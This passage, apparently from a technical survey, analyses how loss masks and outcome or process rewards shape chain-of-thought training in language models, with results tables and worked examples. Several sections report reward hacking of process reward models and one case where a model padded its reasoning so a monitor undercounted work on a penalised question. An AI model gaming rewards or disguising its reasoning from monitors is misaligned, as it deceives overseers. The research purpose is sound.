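Skipping the reasoning block also lowered accuracy only slightly on GSM8K. Under empty-think, Qwen3-8B left 22% of its blocks empty and never finished another 18%, and responses with unfinished reasoning contain no usable answer. The reported rates imply that the model solved more than 90% of the problems where it left the block empty, and that unfinished reasoning caused almost all of its drop in accuracy from 95% to 80%.

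Unfinished reasoning also explains most of the apparent drop in accuracy from masking in chemistry. Qwen3-8B got 54% of the questions right with empty-think and 43% with masked-think. But with masked-think it failed to finish its reasoning on 18% of the questions, and it got 53% of the rest right. The questions it finished may have been easier, so this doesn't prove that the two models were equally good.

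Masking can preserve a model's reasoning but still lower its accuracy. After masked-think training, Llama-R1-8B reasoned on every GSM8K problem, but its accuracy fell from 86% to 72%. The reasoning that Qwen3-8B still produced declined less in quality, even under empty-think. GPT-5-mini judged 94 of 100 of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K solutions to be sound before fine-tuning and 92 of 100 afterwards.

### Bare answers compared with worked solutions

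*MathShikkha* offers a cleaner comparison because its answer-only responses contain no explanation. It trains four models on 1,030 problems, with or without reasoning generated by GPT-5.4 before the answer.

On 291 new problems from the same collection, reasoning in the training data made no significant difference for three of the models. They scored 47 to 49% after training on answers alone and 2 to 5 points lower after training on reasoning. The weakest model started from 29.6% and gained 18.6 points from the reasoning.

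On a separate benchmark, BanglaMATH, all four models did better after training on reasoning, by 20 to 28 points. Training on answers alone left three of them less accurate than before fine-tuning.

Since the mask was the same in both conditions, the text must have made the difference. The answer-only models may have learned shortcuts that work only on familiar problems, like Tsilivis and colleagues' internalised counters. Or they may have learned to answer immediately, even though they could still reason in writing. To test this, one could make the answer-only models write out their reasoning on BanglaMATH. If their accuracy recovered, the second explanation would be right.

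Models trained on reasoning also wrote out steps that people could inspect, although those steps did not always reliably show how the models got their answers. When people checked the models' solutions, 15.4% of the correct answers rested on invalid reasoning.

### Scoring only the tokens that the answer depends on

When the data do contain reasoning, the loss need not cover all of it. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, score only tokens whose replacement leads to a wrong answer. They find these tokens as follows:

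1. The model solves a GSM8K training problem, always choosing its most likely next token. They keep the solution only if the answer is correct.
2. At each position, they replace the token with the model's second choice, let the model finish the solution from there, and check the answer.
3. They do the same with the model's third choice.
4. If both replacements lead to a wrong answer, the token is critical and its loss counts. All other tokens get a mask of zero.

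Replacing "calculate" with "determine", for instance, would usually leave the answer unchanged. In `3 + 4 + 5 = 7 + 5 = 12`, the `7` would be critical, because replacing it with an 8 would probably lead the model to write 13.

Between 6.7% and 11.6% of the tokens were critical, depending on the model. The table gives average accuracy over eleven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Loss on every token | Loss on critical tokens |
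|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.3 | 49.3 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 61.1 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8 | 38.7 | 39.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 33.2 | 39.7 | 42.3 |

Training on critical tokens also worked better than training on an equal number of tokens chosen by how uncertain the model was or how much attention they received. The half-point gain for Llama is too small to rely on, especially as Ruan and colleagues report the best of nine training configurations for each method. The gains of about six points for the two Qwen2.5 models are more convincing.

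The models trained on their own solutions, which contained no steps that were new to them. Loss on every token increases a model's confidence in all its choices, including those where another word would do as well. The critical-token mask leaves such choices open. In line with this, models trained with the mask were more likely to find a correct solution when given several attempts, and reached higher accuracy in later reinforcement learning.

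Most of the critical tokens were numbers, with shares ranging from just over half in Llama 3.1 8B to more than 80% in Qwen2.5-7B. But scoring every number did not work as well as scoring only the critical tokens. It gave Qwen2.5-7B part of the benefit and left Llama much worse than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Selective masking might also lead the model to start computing the next number at the unscored words between numbers, but the accuracy figures do not show whether this happens.

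### The tokens with the highest loss

Even when the loss is computed on every token, a minority of tokens supplies most of the training signal. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, fine-tuned models on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to about 500,000 mathematics problems. For Qwen3-8B, about 55% of the tokens had a loss below 0.1 before training, and about 75% did afterwards. Since the average loss ended at roughly 0.2 to 0.3, the remaining quarter must have contributed at least 60% of the total loss.

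The highest losses were on words that open a new line of thought, such as "Perhaps" and "Another". Ruan and colleagues' method mostly selects numbers, which were no harder for the models to predict than other tokens. Qwen2.5-7B gave these critical tokens an average probability of 0.905 and the rest 0.904. High loss is therefore a poor guide to which tokens the answer depends on. A word like "Perhaps" may have a high loss because many other words would fit.

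Low average loss does not guarantee good training either. Li and colleagues also trained on gpt-oss-120b's solutions to the same problems (gpt-oss-120b is an open model from OpenAI). The loss stayed around 0.6, but Qwen3-8B averaged 62.7% on five benchmarks, versus 57.4% after training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. DeepSeek-R1's text has more routine tokens, which lower the average loss, and it also jumps between ideas more often without following them through.

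Selecting the training data improved the results with the same loss mask. Qwen3-8B's average rose to 59.6% when it was trained on only the half of DeepSeek-R1's solutions with the smallest share of steps containing words like "Perhaps".

### Leaving wrong attempts out of the loss

Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, use a mask to let a model read mistakes without training it to write them. Their models write an answer, then a critique, and then a revision if the critique finds an error. During supervised training, the researchers compare the first answer with the known solution. If it is wrong, they leave that attempt out of the loss but still include the critique and the revision.

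When Han and colleagues removed this mask, Qwen2.5-3B did worse on every benchmark in the comparison. They conclude that the model had started to reproduce the faulty reasoning. But even with the mask, supervised training lowered average accuracy over eight benchmarks from 43.6% to 39.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 34.1% to 26.5% for the 3-billion-parameter one. Both models passed their original scores only after reinforcement learning.

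### Reasoning written after the answer

A model can also answer first and explain afterwards, as in `3 + 4 + 5 = 12, because 3 + 4 = 7 and 7 + 5 = 12`. The explanation can't help the model the way a chain of thought does, because the model has already written `12`.

Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, nevertheless found that models answer more accurately when they have to justify their answers afterwards. Part of this effect needs no training. Across ten open models and nine benchmarks, asking for an immediate answer followed by a justification scored about 2 points higher than asking for an immediate answer alone. The request for a justification is already in the prompt when the model answers, so it can influence the answer directly.

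They then trained the models on their own justifications for about 3,500 mathematics problems. The loss covers only the justification:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(c_i \mid x, y, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the correct answer and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the tokens of the justification. With the same prompt, training added another 0.8 points on average. This gain must come from changed weights, because the model still answers before it writes any justification.

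Placing the answer before the reasoning is not new. Sin and colleagues cite Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace's *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024), which trained small models on a teacher's reasoning placed after the answer. They also cite 2025 studies of vision tasks in which training a model to answer first and then explain worked less well than training it without reasoning.

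To test the mask, they trained three models with and without loss on the answer. The two right-hand columns below show percentage accuracy averaged over three runs. The column before them shows the models' accuracy before this training, with the same prompt. AMC 10 is a school mathematics competition, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

| Model | Benchmark | Prompt only | Loss on answer and justification | Loss on justification only |
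|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | AMC 10 | 10.79 | 9.75 | 10.86 |
| | GPQA | 42.92 | 40.90 | 42.87 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 45.57 | 44.90 | 45.70 |
| Ministral 3 14B | AMC 10 | 15.51 | 14.51 | 16.01 |
| | GPQA | 39.78 | 35.51 | 39.68 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 54.57 | 51.43 | 54.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AMC 10 | 33.03 | 32.01 | 33.15 |
| | GPQA | 49.21 | 48.09 | 49.36 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 53.37 | 51.67 | 53.31 |

Leaving the answer out of the loss gave higher accuracy than including it in all nine cases, by 0.80 to 4.17 points. Sin and colleagues take this as evidence that a model's answers can improve without direct training on them. The prompt-only results suggest instead that leaving the answer out mainly prevented a drop in accuracy. Compared with prompting the model without fine-tuning, training on the justification alone changed accuracy by only about 0.1 points on average, while adding loss on the answer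 lowered it in every case.

The damage resembles what happened to the answer-only models in *MathShikkha*. Loss on an immediate answer trains the model to produce the number in a single pass, even for problems it can't solve that way. It may then learn to guess or memorise answers, which wouldn't help on new questions.

### How a later justification could improve an earlier answer

The average gain from training is small, at 0.8 points. Sin and colleagues suggest that loss on later text could improve an answer that comes before it through the future-loss gradient, and cite Wu and colleagues' work on pre-caching. In the example, the loss on the `7` in the justification could train the model to compute 3 + 4 by the first equals sign, where it can also use the result to predict `12`.

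Circuit sharing could have the same effect. The loss on the `12` in `7 + 5 = 12` trains the model to add, which may also improve its addition at the first equals sign. Training a model on its own mathematical text could also improve its answers in more general ways, for example by making it more familiar with this kind of problem.

Rofin and colleagues' method could separate the two routes. Sin and colleagues fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, which makes the experiment fairly easy to set up:

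| Added weights | Gradients from the justification to earlier positions | What can improve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One set for the whole text | Allowed | Both routes |
| One set for the whole text | Blocked | Circuit sharing |
| Separate set for the justification | Allowed | Future-loss gradients |
| Separate set for the justification | Blocked | Neither |

The last row is a check on the method, because the weights that produce the answer would receive no gradient and so the answers could not change. If the gain remained in the second row and disappeared in the third, circuit sharing would explain it. The opposite result would support pre-caching. Because the average gain is only 0.8 points, the experiment would need many runs, or a task on which justifications help more.

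### Observed effects of each mask

| Loss covers | Loss leaves out | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Question, empty reasoning block and response | Nothing | Two of four models stopped reasoning in chemistry |
| Question and response | Empty reasoning block | Three of four models reasoned in chemistry at least as often as before |
| Bare answer, with no reasoning in the data | Question | Similar to training on reasoning for three of four models on familiar problems, but 20–28 points worse for all four on a separate benchmark |
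| Critical tokens | About nine tenths of the solution | 0.5–6.4 points better than loss on every token |
| Critique and revision | Wrong first attempt | Better than including the attempt, in the one model tested |
| Justification after the answer | Question and answer | 0.8–4.2 points better than including the answer, but about the same as prompting without training |

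## Where does the training signal land when reward judges the outcome or each step?

In supervised fine-tuning, the text is fixed, and a mask determines which of its tokens count toward the loss. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text, and the reward determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each token. Developers can give one reward for a whole response or a separate reward for each step, and this choice is also a form of loss placement.

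### The policy gradient

Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ writes a response $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$ to a question $x$ and receives a reward $R(o)$. Its average reward over all possible responses is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_o p_\theta(o \mid x)\, R(o)$$

The reward for a given response doesn't depend on the weights, so training can only change the probabilities. The gradient of a probability $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. This gives the policy gradient:

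$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_o\Big[R(o)\sum_{t=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})\Big]$$

In practice, developers replace the reward with an advantage $A_t$, which measures how much better the result was than expected:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_o\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})\Big]$$

Without the advantage, each term is the ordinary next-token gradient with its sign reversed. The advantage therefore weights each term as a loss mask would, except that it can be negative and depends on what the model wrote.

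*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, uses a method called GRPO to calculate the advantage. The model writes 16 responses to each question. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the response receives this same number, whether it belongs to the reasoning or the answer. (PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate a separate advantage for each token, even when the only reward is for the outcome.)

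The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a process reward as a sum, $\sum_k r_k$, where $r_k$ is the reward for step $k$. Each step can have its own advantage if training keeps these rewards separate, but if training adds them up first, all tokens share one advantage, as they do with an outcome reward.

### A correct step before a wrong answer

Suppose a model makes four attempts at `3 + 4 + 5 =`, and two of them are correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so correct attempts have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1.

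One of the wrong attempts is `7 + 5 = 13`. The outcome reward gives all five tokens an advantage of −1. A process reward might give +1 to the correct step, `7 + 5 =`, and −1 to `13`.

The effect on each token also depends on its probability $p$. As the written token's score rises, its log-probability rises at a rate of $1 - p$. The last three columns show this rate multiplied by the advantage. A negative number means training makes the token less likely.

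| Token | Predicted at position | Probability | Outcome reward | Process reward | Outcome reward, reasoning terms dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `7` | 6 | 0.25 | −0.75 | +0.75 | 0 |
| `+` | 7 | 0.80 | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| `5` | 8 | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| `=` | 9 | 0.90 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| `13` | 10 | 0.20 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

The outcome reward discourages the `7`, although it was correct. With `8 + 5 = 12`, it encourages a wrong step because the answer happens to be right. Over many attempts, these errors can average out if `7` leads to the right answer more often than `8` does.

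### Two routes to the reasoning positions

No gradient passes through the choice of a token. Once the model has sampled `7`, that token becomes the input at position 7, and a slight change in the weights would not change it. Backpropagation from the answer therefore can't show that a different token would have been better. The model learns which steps to write mainly from the terms for the reasoning tokens themselves, so the policy gradient has to include those terms.

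The hidden states at those positions are different, because they change smoothly with the weights. The answer position reads them through attention, so the gradient of the answer's log-probability passes back into them. With a separate copy of the weights $\theta_i$ for each position, as before, the answer's term is

$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{answer}) = A\sum_{i=1}^{10} \nabla_{\theta_i} \log p_\theta(\text{answer})$$

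The terms for positions 6 to 9 train the hidden computation the model does while writing its reasoning, so an outcome reward trains both that computation and the written text. Dropping the reasoning terms removes most of the pressure on the text, but the terms for positions 6 to 9 still train the hidden computation.

Baherwani and colleagues used this placement when they trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning. On multiplication, the model settled within about 30 training steps on filler made up of NATO alphabet words, colours and fruits, although no reward term favoured them. The answer's gradient, acting through the hidden states and shared weights, had evidently changed which filler the model chose but not how useful the filler was.

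The weight on the answer's term also matters. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, let the model write its reasoning $z$ and then insert the correct answer $y^*$ themselves. The reward is the probability that the model gives to this answer:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[p_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big)\Big]$$

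Two earlier methods give the answer's term a fixed weight of 1. After the faulty step `8 + 5 =`, they train the model to write `12` anyway, which it can do only by disregarding its own text. If the model gives `12` a probability of 0.1 there, Zhou and colleagues' method reduces the weight to 0.1. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the fixed weight encourages poor reasoning, but did not test this separately. Their method raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 33.3% to 46.9%, about the same as training with a specialised language model that checks the answers.

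### Similar answers, different reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on word problems. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, and people then checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each version.

Some versions trained on human solutions, which counts as process feedback because the training covers every step. Others generated their own solutions and trained on those with correct answers. Reward models, which predict whether a solution or step is correct, also helped choose solutions for training and for the final answer.

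| Training | Method of choosing the final solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward from outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
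| Human solutions, then process reward | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Outcome and process feedback led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but models rewarded directly for correct answers reached them through faulty reasoning much more often. The rates of faulty reasoning are uncertain. In the third row, for example, the rate is 2.1% if two raters must find an error and 22.8% if one is enough.

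The result in the fifth row is surprising because the method used no labels for individual steps. Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model only on whether final answers were correct, but found that its predictions agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with its own training labels. A reward model trained on outcomes can therefore behave like one trained on steps, although they caution that this may be specific to GSM8K.

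*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process feedback on harder problems. OpenAI had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A process reward model trained on these labels scored each solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that its steps were correct. The top-scoring solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 competition problems, a higher rate than with an outcome reward model or a majority vote. Process labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of reward model on the same solutions.

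However, Lightman and colleagues never used these rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions. They showed that process labels produce a better reward model, but they didn't test whether it stays reliable once a model is trained to score well on it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and outcome-only training

DeepSeek avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of its model, from a base model using two simple rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

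Responses grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens during training, although the reward did not directly favor length. This is consistent with the policy gradient. If longer attempts are correct more often, all their tokens receive a positive advantage more often, including those that start another line of thought or check a result.

R1-Zero, which was trained with outcome reward, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. For the final model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly lowered performance.

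DeepSeek had also tried process reward models early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from its first report, the developers gave them up because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. Learned reward models were also vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task, and retraining them took additional resources.

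### Training on a fifth of the tokens

An outcome reward gives all tokens the same advantage, but some tokens matter far more than others. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, sorted tokens by the entropy of the model's prediction:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is near zero when the model gives almost all the probability to one token, and high when it spreads the probability over many. In Qwen3-8B's reasoning, about half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01. The highest values often occurred at words such as "however", "suppose" and "wait", where the reasoning can continue in different ways.

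They then set the policy gradient terms to zero for all but the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The table gives average accuracy and response length over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top fifth | Length, all tokens | Length, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
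| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

Training on only the other four fifths worked much worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the high-entropy tokens let the model explore different approaches.

Part of the explanation is simply that a token the model is nearly certain of has almost no gradient. In the worked example, the `=` had a probability of 0.9 and an effect of only 0.1. Dropping 80% of the tokens therefore removes far less than 80% of the training signal. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) gives a related mathematical bound that rules out large expected reward-driven changes where entropy is low.

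The dropped tokens include many pieces of mathematical expressions, so the mask removes direct training at many of the places where the model writes its calculations, though the hidden states there still receive gradients from later high-entropy tokens. Supervised training can favour different tokens. Ruan and colleagues' critical tokens were mostly numbers, which their models already predicted with confidence, and training on only those tokens also beat training on all of them. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which sorts tokens by how widely they spread their attention, reports that training on selected tokens can sharply shorten responses or make reasoning unstable.

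### What reinforcement learning changes in the text

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning. Given the same preceding text, the model's predictions were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions under one training method and 98% under another. Supervised fine-tuning changed the predictions at many more positions.

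The team then had the base model write solutions to AIME 2024 problems, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever their predictions differed strongly. Under the first method, replacing about 8% of the tokens raised accuracy from 8% to over 44%, the trained model's level. Conversely, replacing about 10% of the trained model's tokens with the base model's lowered its accuracy to about 8%. Most of the replacements looked as reasonable to a human reader as the originals.

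The changes were largest on average at the beginning of a response, with a smaller increase near the end. Some changes occurred where the base model had been confident, so we can't identify all the tokens that matter by entropy alone.

In the first experiment, the base model generated about 92% of the tokens, and accuracy still matched the trained model's. Most of the gain must therefore come from better choices at a few positions rather than better hidden computation everywhere, although the trained model's hidden computation may have informed those choices. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about arithmetic, finding that reinforcement learning changed the models' final output probabilities but did not reshape their internal representations of reasoning errors. These results suggest that outcome reward works mainly through the text, even though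 the gradient can reach hidden states.

### When the answer doesn't need the reasoning

Outcome reward encourages every token of a correct response, even if the answer never depended on the reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this dependence by cutting the reasoning short. They stopped it after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, made the model answer, and compared the probability $p_k$ of its original answer with the probability $p_T$ after the full reasoning:

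$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A causal importance of reasoning (CIR) near zero means the model would have given the same answer before writing any reasoning.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks with outcome reward. The causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. They also trained models to answer immediately, without reasoning first. On tasks where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow, the immediate answers were about 5 points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, answers with reasoning were 18 points more accurate.

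This doesn't prove that outcome reward moves reasoning into hidden states. Tasks with low causal importance at the end of training often had low values at the start, so in many cases the model may never have needed to write its reasoning, and outcome reward gave it no incentive to start.

Yu and colleagues changed this on eight of the tasks by first fine-tuning the model on 64 examples of reasoning from a stronger model, with the loss on the reasoning but not the answer. After reinforcement learning, causal importance reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples, and accuracy was also higher. In a separate experiment, adding causal importance to the reward raised causal importance without lowering accuracy.

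Reasoning can be wrong even when a correct answer depends on it. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined correct responses and found more faulty reasoning on harder problems. On the problems the models failed to learn, the quality of the reasoning stayed low throughout training.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) shows theoretically that outcome reward eventually teaches the correct steps if they lead to correct answers sufficiently more often than wrong steps do. Training time grows with the square of the number of steps. If the base model often fails even after a correct step, training may settle on wrong steps instead. In the example, if the model can't add 7 and 5, outcome reward does little to favor `7` over `8`.

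### Credit for individual steps

Much recent work on reasoning tries to credit each step separately without human labels. One approach measures how much a step changes the chance of success. Suppose the model solves the sum in 50% of all attempts, in 80% of those that begin with `7`, and in 10% of those that begin with `8`. The advantage of `7` is then 0.80 − 0.50 = +0.30, and the advantage of `8` is −0.40. Nobody has to check that 3 + 4 is 7, but estimating these rates takes many attempts from each step.

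The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a theoretical basis for this approach. If the training objective also rewards the model for keeping its choices varied, the ideal reward for a step equals its advantage under the best possible policy. This differs from a reward for correctness because a true but useless statement doesn't improve the chance of success and so gets no reward.

*STARE* (2026) identifies a mismatch between the single advantage that tokens share and what each token contributes. It keeps the outcome reward but reweights the tokens that most affect entropy, to prevent the model from becoming too certain too early.

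Even a simple process reward can help small models. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with rewards based on the share of steps that match a reference solution, the final answer, or a mixture of both.

| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
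| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

This process reward judged the steps, but it gave each response a single score that applied to all its tokens. The benefit may have come from giving the model more to learn from. If all five attempts at a problem are wrong, their outcome rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, but scores based on the steps can still be higher for a nearly correct attempt than for a nonsensical one.

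The reasoning did not improve along with the answers. In a check of 45 problems, 22% of solutions were logically sound under pure process reward, compared with 40% under pure outcome reward and 60% under the 0.9 and 0.1 mixture. Palandye and colleagues report that the model trained with pure process reward tended to write too many steps and contradict itself. In their abstract, they nevertheless claim that process reward produces more valid steps. The sample is small, but it shows that rewarding a model for matching individual steps doesn't guarantee a coherent argument.

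### How models exploit process rewards

Learned process rewards are easier to exploit than a check of the final answer, because the reward model can mis-score a step. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes models that learned to put everything into one very long step, and others that wrote no real steps at all. In the second case, the reward model gave high scores to meaningless text because it scored each step without information about whether a solution would follow.

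The single enormous step came from how training calculated the advantage. It compared each step with an average reward in a way that penalised responses with more steps, even when their total reward was the same. The model could avoid the penalty by not dividing its work into steps. Adding a reward for verified correct answers helped, but one run with doubled process rewards still collapsed at training step 365.

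*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found the same kinds of failure. Models trained against a reward model that had learned from human labels ended up writing empty or nonsensical responses. A reward model trained without such labels eventually led Qwen2.5-7B to write a single step and stop. With another reward model, trained on labels from the unsupervised one, Qwen2.5-7B again wrote a single step, but a long one containing the full solution.

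*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the judge's scores to select responses for training, keeping correct answers with highly rated reasoning and wrong answers with poorly rated reasoning. The reward still depends on the answer rather than directly on the scores, so the model gains less from producing reasoning that the judge rates highly. This improved both accuracy and the quality of the reasoning.

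The case for process reward is strongest where a program can check the steps, or where outcome reward is too sparse for a weak model to learn from. It is weaker for open-ended reasoning, where labels cost more and judges make more mistakes. Process reward also scores the text of the steps directly, so a model can learn to write steps that score well without using them to reach its answer. On present evidence, it seems safer to base the reward on a verified outcome and use judgements of the steps only to select or weight responses.

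### Length penalties charge only for written tokens

Long reasoning is expensive, so developers often subtract a charge for each token:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda n$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens written and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. Computation in hidden states adds nothing to $n$, so the penalty favours it over written computation whenever both give the right answer.

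Suppose the per-token penalty $\lambda$ is 0.05. The correct response `7 + 5 = 12` gets a reward of 0.75, and the immediate answer `12` gets 0.95. If the model is right 90% of the time when it writes out its reasoning, answering immediately gives a higher average reward once its accuracy without reasoning exceeds 70%. In general, skipping the reasoning gives a higher average reward whenever the loss in accuracy is smaller than $\lambda$ times the number of tokens saved.

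*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested this kind of penalty on Llama 3.2 1B, with $\lambda = 0.005$. The table shows accuracy and response length before training and after 50 steps, with the average reward these figures imply.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% → 35.6% | 78 → 29 | 0.15 → 0.21 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% → 8.1% | 97 → 40 | −0.33 → −0.12 |
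| MultiArith | 97.8% → 83.9% | 41 → 18 | 0.77 → 0.75 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% → 54.3% | 40 → 17 | 0.44 → 0.46 |

On three of the four benchmarks, the average reward rose while accuracy fell. The model mostly dropped reasoning it still needed instead of carrying it out in hidden states.

When all tokens in a response share one advantage, a length penalty discourages every token in a long response, including the essential ones. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead estimates how much each step raises the log-probability of the correct answer, and puts most of the penalty on the steps that contribute least. This shortened reasoning by 64.3% on average and raised accuracy by 5.7% relative to the original model. Much of the reasoning was evidently redundant, so shorter text alone doesn't show that the model has moved any reasoning into its hidden states.

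A penalty can also move text instead of removing it. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B two questions at once and penalised the share of its reasoning that it devoted to the second. When a monitor checked for work on the second question within the reasoning about the first, the model padded the reasoning about the first, which made the second question's share look smaller. Removing the reasoning about the second question lowered accuracy on that question, but removing the reasoning about the first did not.

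### Accuracy without written reasoning

If outcome reward greatly improved hidden computation, reasoning models should also do better when they answer immediately. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested this on Jev, a model that makes decisions in a single pass, and on open models that answer the same way. All of them scored 21 to 38 points lower on questions that required reasoning than on questions that didn't. Starting from a model trained to reason did not help, because that model used what it had learned about reasoning only when it could write. On one set of artificial problems, a 4-billion-parameter version built on such a model scored 50%, compared with 70% for one built on an ordinary model.

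Larger models also depend on written steps for hard problems. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 39.4% of problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, with its reasoning mode off, and 60.6% when the prompt asked it to reason in its visible response.

On easier problems, the need for written steps can disappear quickly. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.2 solved only 23% of Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic problems and 33% of their multiplications, while GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of their problems. Discarded responses may have skewed both models' scores, as they probably did Claude Opus 4.6's. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about how it trained the two models to show whether reward, scale or something else explains the improvement.

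Training can't remove the need for written steps altogether. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that, on tasks whose steps can't run in parallel, if a model's reasoning is replaced with text that doesn't depend on what the model wrote, its accuracy falls to the highest level any transformer could reach without reasoning, however it was trained. Reward can bring a model closer to that limit but can't raise it. Arithmetic with five to seven operations evidently falls within the limit for the largest models.

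## Can loss design keep the reasoning that matters in readable text?

Written reasoning is useful for oversight only if the answer depends on the written steps and a reader can follow them. In `3 + 4 + 5 = 7 + 5 = 12`, both conditions hold if the model used the `7` to reach `12`. If dots replace the steps and the model adds the numbers at those positions, the answer depends on what the model computes there, but a reader can't follow the addition. If the model had already computed 12 while processing the question, the steps are readable, but the answer doesn't depend on them.

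Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, split dependence into three properties. Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if the prompt adds no further information about the answer, and necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer. For a prompt $P$, reasoning $C$ and answer $A$, the first two are

$$H(A \mid C) \text{ is low}, \qquad I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

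where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty and $I$ the information that the prompt still adds. Necessity has no such formula, because one can establish it only by intervening on the reasoning.

Reasoning can be readable but incomplete. Suppose we add to the prompt that a professor thinks the answer is 13, and the model writes `7 + 5 =` and then `13`. The hint changed the answer but doesn't appear in the steps.

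### Testing whether the answer depends on the steps

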